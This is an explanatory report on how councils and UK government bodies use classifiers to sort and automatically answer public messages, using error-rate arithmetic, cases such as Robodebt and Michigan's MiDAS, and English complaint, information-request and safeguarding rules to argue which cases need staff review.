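# Testing a public body's message classifier before it may reply on its own, and sending sensitive cases to staff

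## How public bodies sort and answer messages automatically

Councils, government departments and regulators receive thousands of letters, emails, web forms and chat messages, and many now use software to sort them by subject and pass them to the right team. Some also let the software send autonomous replies, which go to a member of the public without a member of staff reading the message first. An autonomous reply works well for a routine message, one that a standard reply can settle, such as a question about a bin collection day. Complaints, legal queries, and messages from or about a vulnerable person are sensitive cases, for which autonomous replies work badly, so the software has to recognise them before any staff have read them.

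The pressure to automate is growing. Thomas reports in *AI-assisted emails to council adding to ‘volume and complexity’ of staff workload* that Dimitri Batrouni, leader of Newport City Council in Wales, told a scrutiny committee of a 90% rise in valid complaints that residents seemed to have written with AI. Batrouni thought AI could handle simpler enquiries and free staff for harder ones, such as social services cases. This would require software that can tell simple enquiries from harder ones.

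### One email, from arrival to outcome

Suppose a resident emails her council to say that the crew has missed her bin for the third time this month and to ask when somebody will come.

The system first needs clean text. With an email, this means separating the new message from the signature, the older thread underneath and any attachments. Paper takes more work. *Whitemail Insights and Vulnerability Scanner*, from the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), the UK's benefits ministry, describes a process that handles about 25,000 scanned letters and documents a day. Software converts handwriting and print into machine-readable text, then removes personal data before any sorting begins. Later steps use only the extracted text, so they cannot recover a word that the scan garbled.

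Next comes the classifier, the part of the system that assigns a message to a category. One of the simplest in live use screens the online journal through which people on Universal Credit, a UK benefit, write to their case managers. It handles about two million messages a month. According to DWP's *Urgent Journal Messages*, a transparency record from October 2025, the tool searches each message for certain words and phrases, each with its own weight, and turns the total into a probability that the message is urgent. The method is logistic regression:

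p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here z is a starting value plus the weights of the listed phrases in the message. In an example with invented numbers, the starting value is −4 and a message contains two listed phrases, with weights of 2.5 and 3, so z is 1.5 and the probability is 82%. With only the first phrase, the probability is 18%. If a message describes the same problem without using any listed phrase, the probability is 2%. DWP acknowledges that non-standard spelling can also cause the tool to make mistakes.

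Larger models need no word list. The DWP's letter scanner uses BART, a language model from Facebook's AI researchers, which treats each possible label as a statement about the letter and estimates whether the text supports it. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, uses OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to extract details from emailed complaints and queries and open a case from them (ICO, *ICE 360 Case Creation Automation*).

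Many classifiers give each label a confidence score, which may not match how often such labels are right. Say the council's classifier gives the resident's email 0.86 for "missed bin" and 0.11 for "complaint". The system acts on a label only if its score is above a threshold, which people choose. ICO's *Registration Inbox AI* (2022), which answers one kind of email, uses 80%. At that threshold, the resident would get the standard reply about missed bins, but at 90% her email would go to a member of staff, who may notice that a third missed collection in a month is a complaint.

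The system sends a standard reply, prepares a draft for staff, or places the message in a staff queue. A standard reply is often a template that staff approved in advance. Apolitical's *Consular Digital Triage* describes a Foreign Office service for Britons abroad that works this way. Using approved templates prevents the software from inventing a policy, but it can still send the wrong template.

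Manchester City Council's Inbox Assistant handled 3,218 emails to the revenues and benefits inbox in its first month, according to *Local Government AI Email Automation* (Maychell, 2026), an account of the launch by the software's supplier, Netcall. The software sent an instant reply to 653, processed 568 landlords' tenancy changes from start to finish, and categorised the remaining 1,997. The first week's automatic replies told senders that their emails lacked necessary data. The software sorted the emails left for staff into 14 enquiry categories. These figures count emails handled and do not include an error rate.

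### Four degrees of autonomy

Public bodies differ in how much of this chain they leave to software. The software may only sort messages, draft replies, send replies after approval, or reply on its own.

Some public bodies use software only to label or rank messages, and staff do the rest. The DWP's journal tool highlights urgent messages in red on the case manager's dashboard, and staff still review all the others. The ICO's case-creation tool also only sorts messages, and staff manually enter any email it cannot turn into a valid case.

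At the Department for Education (DfE), a member of staff pastes a query into a tool that searches the department's briefing packs and drafts an answer, then checks and edits the draft and copies it into a new email. DfE's *Correspondence Drafter*, a December 2025 record of the pilot, gives an expected coverage of 80% of about 1,000 queries a month and a cut in drafting time from 30 minutes to one. It is unclear whether the department will use the tool for formal complaints, according to Schools Week's *DfE plans to use AI to help answer your emails*. Newport's complaints policy allows AI to help draft correspondence, while officers review the text and decide the outcome, according to Thomas's *Council warns residents over using AI to write complaints*.

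In replying after approval, the system takes a nearly finished reply through a set workflow, and staff release it. The Crown Prosecution Service (CPS), which prosecutes criminal cases in England and Wales, had about 30 staff testing such a system in August 2025. The software fills in letter templates from the case file, and CPS's *Correspondence Drafting Tool* describes several layers of review before a letter is sent. The Foreign Office (FCDO) uses a system close to this type for its general mailbox. FCDO's *Correspondence Triage* describes software that can suggest a standard response, but staff prepare, sign off and release it.

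Requiring a manager's approval catches bad replies only if the manager reads them carefully. South Dublin County Council told The Echo, in *‘We do not use ‘AI’ to generate automated responses’*, that staff handle representations themselves, using Microsoft's Copilot as a support tool, and that a manager approves each response. But Mark Ward, a member of the Irish parliament, complained that some of the replies he received made no sense. One politician's complaint is weak evidence, and he may be wrong about the cause. Still, a hurried manager can approve a bad reply, in which case the third degree protects the sender little better than the fourth.

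A system that replies on its own removes that check. Besides Manchester, Westminster City Council has used chatbots in this way since September 2025. They have taken 33,400 queries and resolved 89.5% of them without staff, according to Technology Record's *Westminster City Council resolves almost 90 per cent of queries*. Those queries were not necessarily resolved correctly. Auckland Council in New Zealand started more narrowly. Its assistant, open to the public since April 2026, takes reports of graffiti, illegal dumping, roaming dogs, missed bins and noise, and the council plans to add more categories over the following months, according to Auckland Council's *New AI assistant for fast, easy problem reporting* (2026).

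A single council can automate its replies to different degrees in different channels. Bath & North East Somerset Council's *Use of AI Technologies* promises that a person will approve any communication before it is final, but it also describes a waste services chatbot that answers common queries directly on the website. Both statements may be true of the channels their writers had in mind. A general assurance that staff check everything is therefore of little use without knowing what happens in each inbox and chat window.

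Nobody has a full count of how many public bodies have reached the fourth degree. The UK government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard guidance for public sector bodies* requires central departments to publish records of their tools but only encourages other bodies to do so. As a result, the best documentation comes from ministries, and much of what is known about councils comes from suppliers and the press. Warwick Law in the Community, a legal clinic at the University of Warwick, sent freedom of information requests to 14 councils in the West Midlands for *The Use of Artificial Intelligence in Local Authority 'Front Door' Triage Services* (2025). Birmingham, Worcestershire and Stoke-on-Trent reported automated triage or chatbots on their phone lines, and Birmingham was also developing automated email replies. At least five others reported no AI at first contact. Interest has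 since moved towards harder work. London boroughs met in May 2026 to explore "agentic" AI, software that carries out several steps of a task by itself. The services listed in LOTI's *Agentic AI in Council Services* include safeguarding referrals as well as council tax enquiries.

### What the error figures mean in one council inbox

Suppose a council receives 20,000 messages a month, of which 600 are sensitive: 400 complaints, 120 legal queries, and 80 messages from or about vulnerable people. Its classifier catches 95% of the sensitive messages and wrongly flags 5% of the other 19,400.

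| | Flagged as sensitive | Treated as routine | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive | 570 | 30 (missed) | 600 |
| Not sensitive | 970 (false alarms) | 18,430 | 19,400 |
| Total | 1,540 | 18,460 | 20,000 |

Recall is the share of sensitive messages that the system flags, here 570 out of 600, or 95%. The miss rate is one minus recall, here 5%, or 30 messages a month. Precision is the share of flagged messages that are sensitive, here 570 out of 1,540, or 37%. Accuracy is the share of all messages that the system labels correctly, here 19,000 (570 plus 18,430) out of 20,000, or 95%. Recall and accuracy match only because the example has the same 5% error rate in both rows.

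The precision of 37%, which means nearly two flags in three are wrong, mostly reflects how rare sensitive messages are. If the same classifier had to find only the 80 messages about vulnerable people, with the same error rates, it would catch 76 of them and raise 996 false alarms, and its precision would drop to 7%. The DWP's journal tool had a precision of 15.3% and a recall of 79.7% in 2024, and the department expects that level of precision for so rare an outcome. PublicTechnology's *DWP deploys algorithm for UC journals to detect risk of harm* (2025) explains that about 15 of every 100 flagged messages are correctly flagged, and that the tool catches about four-fifths of the messages it should.

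With a recall of 79.7%, the DWP's tool misses about one in five urgent messages. The DWP can tolerate this because case managers also read the messages without a flag, so a missed message waits longer but still reaches a person. If the council replied automatically to everything its classifier treated as routine, a classifier with the same recall would miss about 122 of the council's 600 sensitive messages a month, and nobody would read them before the reply went out. The DWP trained its tool on past flags from staff who had flagged only messages containing particular key words, so some urgent messages in the training data are labelled "non-urgent". If the department measured recall against similar labels, 79.7% is too high.

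Accuracy does not show any of this, because 97% of the council's messages are not sensitive and accuracy mostly measures how the system treats those. A system that called all 20,000 messages routine would be right about 19,400 of them, or 97%. That is two percentage points better than the classifier in the table, but the system would miss every complaint, every legal query and every message involving a vulnerable person.

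Accuracy also gives both kinds of error the same weight. A false alarm takes up a few minutes of staff time on a message that a template could have answered. A miss means that a person who needed staff got a standard reply. Suppose the council tries to reduce false alarms by raising the threshold for flagging a message as sensitive. False alarms fall from 970 to 200, and misses rise from 30 to 150. A manager who looked only at accuracy would see an improvement, from 95% to just over 98%, even though recall had fallen from 95% to 75%.

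For this reason a council cannot use overall accuracy to decide whether replies may go out without staff. It needs to know how many sensitive messages the system treats as routine, and what happens to them. Other percentages can be just as misleading. Of the 18,460 messages that the classifier in the table treats as routine, 99.8% are not sensitive. A supplier could truthfully quote that figure, yet if the council let the system answer all of these messages, about one sensitive case a day would get an automatic reply.

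## How a wrong label leads to a harmful reply

Suppose a man writes to the council: "Mum has stopped opening her post and she isn't really eating. I found a red council tax bill on the table. What should I do?" This is a sensitive case because it concerns a vulnerable person. But the message also mentions a council tax bill, and the classifier labels it "council tax payment" with a score of 0.91.

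Every later step depends on the label, because none of them uses the message itself. The label selects a template that explains how to set up a direct debit, which the man did not ask about. The system sends the reply within a minute, marks the case closed and adds it to the month's total of enquiries resolved without staff. The council has a social care team that could visit his mother, but nobody on the team knows that he wrote. The bill stays unpaid, so a separate council tax system sends her a reminder and then a summons, which she does not open.

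If the software had only drafted the reply, a member of staff would have had a chance to notice the first sentence. When the software replies on its own, only the sender can spot the mistake, and he may instead conclude from the prompt, polite answer that this is all the help the council offers.

### Why sensitive messages look routine

Vulnerable people usually write to a council about a bill, a repair or a form, and mention their vulnerability only in passing.

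One message can have two purposes. A woman writes, "Please change my address for council tax. I left on Friday with the kids and he doesn't know where we are." Many classifiers give each message a single label, the one with the highest score, and the scores must add up to 100%, so a high score for one label leaves little for the others. Most of her words concern the move, so "change of address" might get 94% and the label for vulnerable people 4%. The chosen label is accurate but incomplete, and a colleague who checked only whether she had asked to change her address would mark it correct. But if the account is in joint names and the software confirms changes to every account holder, it sends her new address to the man she has left. A classifier that scores each label separately could give both labels a high score, though the council would still have to decide which takes priority.

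Polite complaints can be hard to recognise. A resident might write, "I know you're all busy, but this is the fourth time I've mentioned the light outside my mother's flat. It would be lovely if someone could look." The classifier labels this "street light fault", and the resident gets a fourth message thanking her for reporting the fault. Classifiers usually learn to recognise complaints from messages that staff filed as complaints in the past. If staff filed mostly the angry ones, the polite ones are labelled as fault reports in the training data, and the classifier learns to label similar messages the same way.

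AI-written letters may make this worse. Schools find that parents' AI-generated complaints tend to be longer, more antagonistic and more likely to threaten litigation, according to the law firm Sharpe Pritchard in Local Government Lawyer. If such letters come to dominate the complaints a council uses to train its classifier, two mild sentences about a street light will look even less like a complaint to the classifier. That is conjecture, but a council could test it on its own messages. The firm also warns that irrelevant material can bury the real issue, so a long letter is no safer from being mislabelled.

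People often make legal requests without mentioning a law. A father asks, "Could you send me everything you have about why my son lost his place on the school bus?" The classifier labels this "school transport", and the reply links to a page about who qualifies. He has asked for records, which can start a legal deadline, but he used no words that would be on a list of legal terms.

A message may express distress in only a few words. For example, someone writes, "Can't pay this. Can't do any of it any more." The classifier labels the message "difficulty paying", and the reply contains a form for an instalment plan. The second sentence may be about bills or about the writer's life. A member of staff would ring to find out, but the classifier has to choose a label from the ten words in the message.

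Poor spelling and translation can also lead to a wrong label. A tenant writes, "Owner put us out friday. What paper for moving house with childs?" The classifier labels this "moving home", and the family, which is about to become homeless, receives instructions for opening a new council tax account. Large language models cope with misspelling better than a list of fixed words does. Translation errors are harder to guard against, because software may turn a phrase that means eviction into fluent English about leaving a house, with no sign in the text that anything is missing.

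Sometimes the important information is in an earlier message. Suppose a man emails the council to report that the heating has failed in the flat where he lives with a newborn baby. A week later he replies in the same thread, "Still nothing. Please can somebody ring me?" The software removes the older messages before it classifies an email, so it classifies only his latest one and sends him the council's phone number and opening hours. Keeping the thread would help here, but not if he had made his first report by phone.

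A better model would solve some of these problems. A current large language model would probably detect the danger in the woman's change of address if the council had set it up to report more than one purpose. But no model can use a phone call that is missing from its input, or work out from ten words what a person in distress meant.

### Why a miss costs more than a false alarm

A false alarm takes a few minutes of the council's time and makes the resident wait a little longer. Many false alarms can lengthen the queue and delay people who need help, but staff see each one and can correct the label.

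A miss can leave the sender too late to appeal, without a payment or unsafe, and the council does not find out. If the council in the example answered everything that its classifier treats as routine, the 30 misses a month would count as successes on the dashboard and be mixed in with 18,430 other closed cases. Someone who opened closed cases at random would read about 615 for every miss they found.

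The sender can write again, but the second message goes through the same classifier. A message such as "You didn't answer my question about Mum and the council tax" may well get the same label and the same template reply. Writing again also takes time, confidence and some idea of what the council should have done, and people in trouble may have none of these. A low number of complaints is therefore weak evidence that the automatic replies are good.

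The harm from wrong labels is hard to count from outside because a public body that misses a message usually has no record of missing it. A short list of reported cases would therefore not show how common the problem is. Sharpe Pritchard warns in Local Government Lawyer that AI tools for handling complaints may struggle with nuance or fail to identify safeguarding issues. The firm gives no example of a council or school where this happened, so the warning is a lawyer's judgement and does not establish how common the problem is either.

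Three benefit systems, two in Australia and one in the US state of Michigan, provide firmer evidence of what can happen after software attaches the wrong label to a person, because official investigators later examined the files. All three systems acted on records rather than letters, so they cannot show how often a classifier mislabels a message.

### Robodebt

Robodebt is the common name for an Australian scheme that reclaimed supposed overpayments of benefits. It ran in several versions from early 2015 to late 2019, according to Services Australia, the agency responsible for Centrelink, which pays the benefits. The version launched in July 2016 compared the earnings people had declared with tax office records, then asked them to confirm or correct the figures online. If someone did not respond, the system spread their recorded pay evenly over the period of employment and calculated a debt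 from that. Staff had previously investigated about 20,000 of the riskiest discrepancies a year. The department planned 783,000 reviews for 2016–17, according to the acting Commonwealth Ombudsman's report, *Centrelink's automated debt raising and recovery system* (Glenn, 2017).

An invented example shows how averaging income can create a false debt. A woman earns $26,000 in the first half of the year, then loses her job and claims benefits for the second half. If the tax record shows the job as lasting all year, averaging gives her $1,000 in each of 26 fortnights. The system then counts $1,000 a fortnight as income while she was claiming, and raises a debt.

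Something very similar happened to a woman whom Glenn calls Ms H. She had left her job in November 2010, but her record showed a full year's work, and the system raised a debt of $5,874.53. When she challenged it, an officer wrongly decided that she had worked the whole year. The department then sent her a letter saying that the review was complete and that she did not need to do anything. Eight days later, a debt collection agency demanded the full sum. The department eventually reduced the debt to zero and accepted that it had sent the letter in error. Of everything in the three cases, this letter is most like a wrong standard reply, because it told someone with an urgent problem that she did not need to act. But an officer was partly at fault, so software alone does not explain the error.

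Other people could not respond in time. Ms G said she received her debt notice a few days before giving birth. Her baby was then ill in hospital, and five weeks passed before she could deal with the debt. By then it had gone to collectors. After she produced payslips, the debt fell from $2,914.20 to $610.07. The system had treated her silence as evidence of her earnings. A council makes a similar mistake if it counts an enquiry as resolved because the sender did not write back.

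Centrelink staff could put a "vulnerability indicator" on a person's file, and the department told the Ombudsman that it would not apply the fully automated process to customers it had identified as vulnerable. This protection depended on the indicators being accurate, but Centrelink applied them inconsistently and they often lapsed, according to Schneider's summary of the royal commission's findings, *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*. Rhys Cauzzo, who died by suicide, was one of the people without an indicator. His mother told the commission that she had expected his file to carry one, but it had lapsed, according to the Deniliquin Pastoral Times article *Anguished mum tells how robodebt let down her late son*.

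The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that indicators no longer expire automatically and that staff speak to the person before removing one. It also wanted the agency to document which groups a process excludes and, where possible, to include the method of exclusion in the technical specification. A council that relied on a marker from a resident's earlier contacts would have the same weakness, because a missing marker may mean only that nobody recorded the problem or that the marker expired.

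The New Daily (2023) reports that the government wrongly recovered more than $750 million from 381,000 people, and also gives a minister's figure of 433,000 victims. The commission called the scheme "neither fair nor legal", in a passage Albanese quoted in *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. Yet in 2017 Glenn had been satisfied that the debts were accurate, given the information the department held. The department had not modelled how many debts the averaging would overstate. The software correctly applied faulty rules. A council could repeat this mistake if it checked that every label triggers the right template but not whether the labels are right.

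### Australia's automatic payment cancellations

After Robodebt ended, another Australian system cancelled benefits unlawfully, although staff had looked at each case. The Targeted Compliance Framework sets penalties for job seekers who repeatedly miss appointments or other required tasks. At the last stage, an official at Services Australia decided whether the person had a reasonable excuse. If the official found no such excuse, they recorded the failure, and the system cancelled the payment automatically.

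Until April 2022 the law required the official to impose the penalty. Parliament then changed "must" to "may", so officials had to consider whether cancellation was appropriate even when the person had no reasonable excuse. Somebody who missed a morning appointment but came in that afternoon, for example, might not deserve to lose their income. The agencies changed neither the software nor their procedures, according to the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025). The employment department's policy team assumed that its lawyers knew how the automation worked, and the lawyers assumed that the policy team understood what the new wording required. Quality checks at both agencies missed the problem.

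The system made 985 unlawful cancellations, affecting 964 people, before the department paused them in July 2024. Each person lost four weeks of income support and had to apply again. For 24% of them, the files showed at least one indicator of vulnerability, such as mental illness, homelessness or serious difficulty with reading and language. First Nations people made up 46% of those affected but only about 16% of the people using the employment service. These figures come from a second report, the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025). By December 2025 the government had repaid 604 people a total of $872,963.80, or about $1,445 each on average. The Ombudsman criticised the expectation that people would find old information to support further claims when the agency had caused the error.

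Here, unlike with an automatic reply, a person had assessed every case. But the official recorded only that there was no reasonable excuse, and the software turned that finding into a cancellation that nobody had separately considered. A message label can work the same way. "Change of address" describes the subject of an email, and the council's rule turns that description into a decision that nobody needs to read the email. The rule can also become outdated. If the council changes a policy and forgets to update the template, every automatic reply on that subject is wrong from that day, however accurate the classifier is.

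### Michigan's fraud findings

The Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) came closer to handling messages, because it processed answers from the public. Michigan's unemployment agency used it to look for benefit fraud and switched off the automatic fraud decisions in August 2015. *Opinion and Order Denying Motions*, from the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, describes how it worked. When an employer's wage records did not match a claim, the software sent the claimant a questionnaire. Anybody who did not reply within 10 days online, or 14 days on paper, received a finding of intentional fraud. So did anybody who chose certain multiple-choice answers, even if they also said they had not meant to give false information. The software could not judge intent. It moved the case to "issue closed" and sent the notices. If claimants neither appealed nor paid, their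 tax refunds and wages were seized.

Kristen Mendyk, one of the people who sued, had moved, and the questionnaire and findings went to her old address. Her cases went from awaiting a decision to closed within seconds, between 8 p.m. and 1 a.m. The agency demanded $32,748 and collected $5,983.71. She accepted that she had reported a wrong amount but said it was a mistake.

Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) reports on a review of 62,784 fraud findings that nobody had appealed. The computer alone had decided 40,195 of these, and the agency reversed 85% of them. The widely quoted 93% figure, which appears in Michigan Public's *State review* (2016), comes from an earlier review of only some cases. The agency also said it was refunding more than $20.8 million.

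In most of the reversed cases, people had received money they were not entitled to but had not intended fraud. The software had often correctly detected a problem with the payment but wrongly labelled it as fraud. Because of a fault in importing data, it also often accused people without all the information it needed to reach a finding, according to Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate*. A classifier that receives an email without the earlier thread has a similar lack of information.

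The comparison with MiDAS has limits. The court called the system "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence". It sorted ticked boxes by fixed rules and did not interpret sentences, so its error rate cannot be used to predict that of a modern classifier. It also took money from people, whereas a wrong automatic reply more often does harm by leaving something undone. But MiDAS is still relevant because it put people's answers into categories, sent standard letters and closed cases, and a missing answer had the same effect as an incriminating one.

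Investigators had also handled the other 22,589 cases in the review, and the agency reversed 44% of those. This suggests that human involvement helped, although the agency may have sent investigators a different kind of case, and 44% is still a very high error rate. One likely reason is that staff could apply the same rules as the software, which treated anyone who had not replied as having committed fraud. A consultancy had advised the agency to have the software recommend decisions and an examiner review each one. Examiners would have needed a manager's approval to disagree with the software, so agreeing would have been easier. Council staff would face similar pressure if a sensitive message reached them with a routine label and a finished reply attached.

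## Which cases must go to staff

Before a council can send sensitive cases to staff, it has to decide which cases are sensitive. Ombudsmen, regulators and Parliament have already defined some of them. Their definitions rarely depend on particular words, and some depend on events the message does not mention. The rules below apply in England, where the imagined council is, and some differ elsewhere in the UK.

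Once the council has settled its definitions, it can adopt an always-human rule, which sends every message in a category to staff regardless of the classifier's confidence score. The law seldom requires such a rule, but it gives senders rights and sets deadlines that a template reply usually cannot satisfy.

### Complaints

Two ombudsmen publish codes that cover most complaints to a council. One investigates council services in general, and the other investigates social landlords, including councils that let homes.

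The Local Government and Social Care Ombudsman's *Complaint Handling Code* defines a complaint as "an expression of dissatisfaction, however made". It must be about the standard of a service, or something the organisation, its staff or its contractors did or failed to do. The Housing Ombudsman's *The Complaint Handling Code* has almost the same definition. Under both codes, the sender does not have to use the word "complaint", and a relative or adviser can complain for somebody else.

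Both codes separate complaints from service requests. In the council code, a service request asks the organisation to provide or improve a service, fix a problem or reconsider a decision. It may still express some dissatisfaction, so "The street light is out and the road is pitch dark, which is ridiculous" can be a service request.

According to the Local Government and Social Care Ombudsman's *Guide for complaint managers*, staff can tell a complaint from a first-time report by checking whether the service has already had a reasonable opportunity to put things right. If the person has raised the same or a very similar issue before and remains unhappy with the response, the council should handle the matter as a complaint. Slough Borough Council's *Local Government and Social Care Ombudsman self-assessment against requirements of Code 2025* (2025) shows that its policy also keeps first-time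 reports, such as a faulty street light, out of the complaints process.

This test is hard for a classifier because it depends on the sender's history. Two residents could send identical emails about a third missed bin collection. One reported the first two without result, so her email is a complaint. The other is writing for the first time, so the council may treat his email as a service request. To tell the two cases apart, a classifier would need a record of earlier contacts, including phone calls.

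The housing code is stricter and requires the landlord to offer the choice of making a complaint whenever a resident expresses dissatisfaction. This includes dissatisfaction expressed aloud, which the landlord must log within five days, according to the Housing Ombudsman's *FAQs on the Complaint Handling Code*. Yet the Ombudsman's *Complaint Handling Code 2024 FAQs* give the report of a missed repair appointment as an example of a service request, and most tenants who report one are presumably dissatisfied. A template could offer the choice with a link to the complaints form, which might meet the requirement but would make the tenant start again. A member of staff could instead ask whether the tenant wants to complain and log the complaint immediately.

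Both codes set the same time limits. The organisation has five working days to acknowledge and log a complaint, then ten more to answer it in full. It can normally extend the ten-day period by up to ten working days if it explains why. A sender who is still unhappy can go to a second stage, where someone else considers the complaint and has 20 working days from the acknowledgement to answer.

An automatic receipt does not meet the housing code's requirements for logging a complaint. The landlord must set out its understanding of the complaint and the outcome the resident wants, and ask the resident about anything unclear. The code has no rule about AI, but it says complaint handlers should act independently, keep an open mind and weigh the evidence, which sending a standard reply chosen by the complaint's subject does not involve.

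The delay in handling a mislabelled complaint may also not show up in the council's own performance figures. The time limits may run from the date a service realises that a request was really a complaint, according to the Local Government and Social Care Ombudsman's guide. A complaint could therefore sit among the closed routine messages for two months and still count as answered on time.

The two codes have different legal force. The housing code has been statutory since April 2024, and the Housing Ombudsman can issue an order against a landlord that fails to comply. The Local Government and Social Care Ombudsman describes the council code as "advice and guidance" and says a council needs a good reason to depart from it. Ministers refused to make the council code mandatory in August 2025, as Local Government Lawyer reported, but the ombudsman had already announced in *News from the Ombudsman*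 (2025) that it would apply the code in its casework from April 2026. Staffordshire County Council told residents in *Upcoming changes to our Corporate Complaints Process* to expect shorter response times from that month. Answering complaints by template does not in itself break the law, but a council that does so should expect the ombudsman to judge the result against the code.

Some complaints about children's services, adult social care and public health follow separate statutory procedures. Regulations from 2009 give the council three working days to acknowledge a complaint about adult social care, which leaves little time to find one that was sent to the wrong queue.

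The definition also affects how good a classifier seems. Suppose only 250 of the council's 400 monthly complaints contain the word "complaint", and the classifier finds 240 of those and none of the rest. Recall is 96% if the council counts only messages that use the word, but 60% under the ombudsmen's definition.

### Legal queries

For routing, a legal query is a message that requests information under a legal right, warns of legal action, or challenges a decision through an appeal or review. A question such as "Do I need permission for a garden fence?" concerns the law but may be routine.

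Freedom of information requests are the hardest to separate from ordinary enquiries. A public body normally has 20 working days to say whether it holds the information and to provide it. The request must be in writing, with a real name and an address for the reply, which can be an email address. The sender does not have to mention the Freedom of Information Act or write to a particular member of staff. According to the ICO's *What makes a valid request?*, "almost anything in writing which asks for information" counts. The ICO's example is a resident who asks why the council approved a bar's application for a 24-hour licence. This request is valid even though it asks for an explanation and doesn't mention any records.

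Although a literal reading of this rule would make every question a freedom of information request, the ICO lets public bodies treat a question as a normal enquiry if they can provide the information straight away and the sender has not made clear that they expect a response under the Act. One of its examples is a question about a rubbish collection date. Automatic replies to routine questions therefore have a sound legal basis, provided that they contain the answer. If the council sends the wrong template, it has not provided the information, and the 20 days for responding may already be running.

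The regulator also expects a public body to consider its duties under the Act as soon as the sender is clearly dissatisfied with an informal answer. Staff should therefore read a message such as "That isn't what I asked", even if the original question was routine. Requests for environmental information, which can include information about noise or pollution, do not have to be in writing, so a resident could make one by phone to a voice assistant.

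People can ask for their own data even more informally. According to the ICO's *A guide to subject access* (2026), they can make a subject access request to anyone in the organisation, aloud, in writing or on social media, in any words that make the request clear. The body has one month to respond, and can take up to two more months if the request is complex or the person has made several. The time limit pauses while the body waits for any clarification it reasonably needs, and does not start until the body has received any proof of identity it needs.

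Staff may have to work out several things before answering the father who asked for everything about his son's lost place on the school bus, and a link to the eligibility rules would deal with none of them. The records about his son are personal data, so the council must consider whether the boy is mature enough to make the request himself and, if so, whether he has authorised his father to make it. The policy for allocating places is not personal data, so that part is a freedom of information request with a different deadline. The father may also want to challenge the decision.

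References to legislation are also becoming a less reliable clue, because chatbots can add legal language to messages that do not need it. In advice summarised by the law firm Wiggin, the ICO warns people who use AI to write information requests that it may misstate their rights or cite decisions that do not exist. The ICO encourages authorities to challenge such errors, and staff have to read the request closely to find them.

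A letter before legal action warns that the sender intends to go to court. The deadline for replying depends on the type of claim and usually comes from a pre-action protocol, a set of steps that courts expect both sides to follow before a claim. A council normally has 14 days to answer a letter that threatens judicial review, in which a judge examines whether a public body acted lawfully. A landlord has 20 working days to answer a tenant's letter of claim about poor housing conditions. People without lawyers may not know the format that the judicial review protocol suggests. A message such as "If this isn't sorted by Friday I'm taking you to court" may be an angry remark or the start of a claim, and a lawyer should decide which it is.

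Such a letter does not cancel the complaint. Local Government Lawyer's *Housing Ombudsman "remains concerned"* reports that Richard Blakeway, the Housing Ombudsman, had seen landlords close complaints because a tenant had begun the pre-action steps or had only sought legal representation. He told them these steps are not legal proceedings. Under the housing code, proceedings start only when the claim reaches the court. A classifier that gives each message one label would send the tenant's letter either to the lawyers or to the complaints team, when both need it.

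Appeals have deadlines for both the sender and the council. A person refused help with homelessness normally has 21 days to request a review, and the council then usually has eight weeks to complete it. A person who disagrees with a housing benefit decision has one month to ask for a reconsideration or to appeal. If a standard reply suggests that the person has done everything necessary, their time can run out while they wait. If the council does not answer a formal challenge to a parking penalty within 56 days, it has to cancel the penalty.

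People seldom need to name the law that gives them the right to appeal, though some appeals must be in writing and give reasons. "You've counted my daughter's wages and she moved out in March" could be a challenge to a benefit decision or a report of a change of circumstances. Staff can find out which by checking the date of the last decision letter. Sending appeals to the complaints team doesn't solve the problem, because many councils' complaints processes exclude matters that have a separate appeal route.

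### Vulnerable people

Public bodies agree less about who is vulnerable. The DWP was unsure whether it had a definition. Its written evidence to MPs referred to a "description" of vulnerability, but in February 2025 one of its directors told them about a "definition". In *Safeguarding vulnerable claimants* (2025), Debbie Abrahams, chair of the House of Commons Work and Pensions Committee, asked which term reflected the department's position. The minister, Timms (2025), replied that "definition" might be better. Broadly, the department considers people vulnerable if they have complex needs and need extra support to get benefits and use its services safely. It has no fixed list of vulnerabilities, because people's circumstances change and anyone can become vulnerable.

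The difference between the two words matters more for software than for an experienced case manager, who can respond to a loose description by asking another question. But staff have to label messages one by one to train or test a classifier, and two careful people may disagree about whether an email shows "complex needs". If a council copied the DWP's wording without adding examples, its labels would depend partly on who applied them.

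Other definitions of vulnerability serve narrower purposes. The Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates banks and insurers, counts customers as vulnerable if their circumstances make them especially susceptible to harm, particularly when a firm does not take enough care. Homelessness law gives priority to people who are vulnerable because of old age, mental illness, disability or another special reason. The Supreme Court ruled in 2015 that councils must assess this by comparing the applicant with an ordinary person who becomes homeless. Someone who does not meet that test could still be in danger if nobody reads their email.

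Under the Care Act 2014, a council must make enquiries, or have somebody else make them, when it has reasonable cause to suspect that an adult in its area needs care and support, is experiencing or at risk of abuse or neglect, and cannot protect themselves because of those needs. Neglect can include self-neglect, so a son who writes that his mother has stopped eating and opening her post may give the council reason to find out more.

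None of these definitions is enough by itself for sorting an inbox. The Care Act's conditions are too narrow, because one email rarely establishes all three. A definition based on personal characteristics would be too broad. If a quarter of the council's messages came from people who are over 65 or disabled, that definition would flag 5,000 messages a month, making the 80 that need attention hard to find.

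A more useful definition covers any message that gives reason to think somebody may come to harm, or may be unable to use a service safely, unless a member of staff adapts the response. It includes a change of address request from a woman who has fled with her children, because the usual confirmation letter could endanger her. It excludes an order for a garden waste bin from an 82-year-old who mentions no difficulty. The message may also come from a neighbour or relative of the person at risk. A social worker should see "There's shouting next door every night and the little ones are always crying", even though it fits a council's noise category well.

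When the council has reasonable cause to suspect that a child is suffering or likely to suffer significant harm, the Children Act 1989 requires it to make enquiries. Under statutory guidance, a social worker should decide on the next steps within one working day of a referral. The Care Act sets no fixed number of days for adults, but urgent cases cannot wait in a backlog of emails.

People who are homeless can apply for help from any department of a council, without filling in a form or mentioning homelessness law. The tenant who wrote "Owner put us out friday" may already have applied. Families with children are usually in priority need. If the council has reason to believe that the family is homeless, eligible and in priority need, it must provide temporary accommodation while it investigates, however the classifier scored the message. If only software processed the message, the council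 would probably still struggle to argue that it had not received it.

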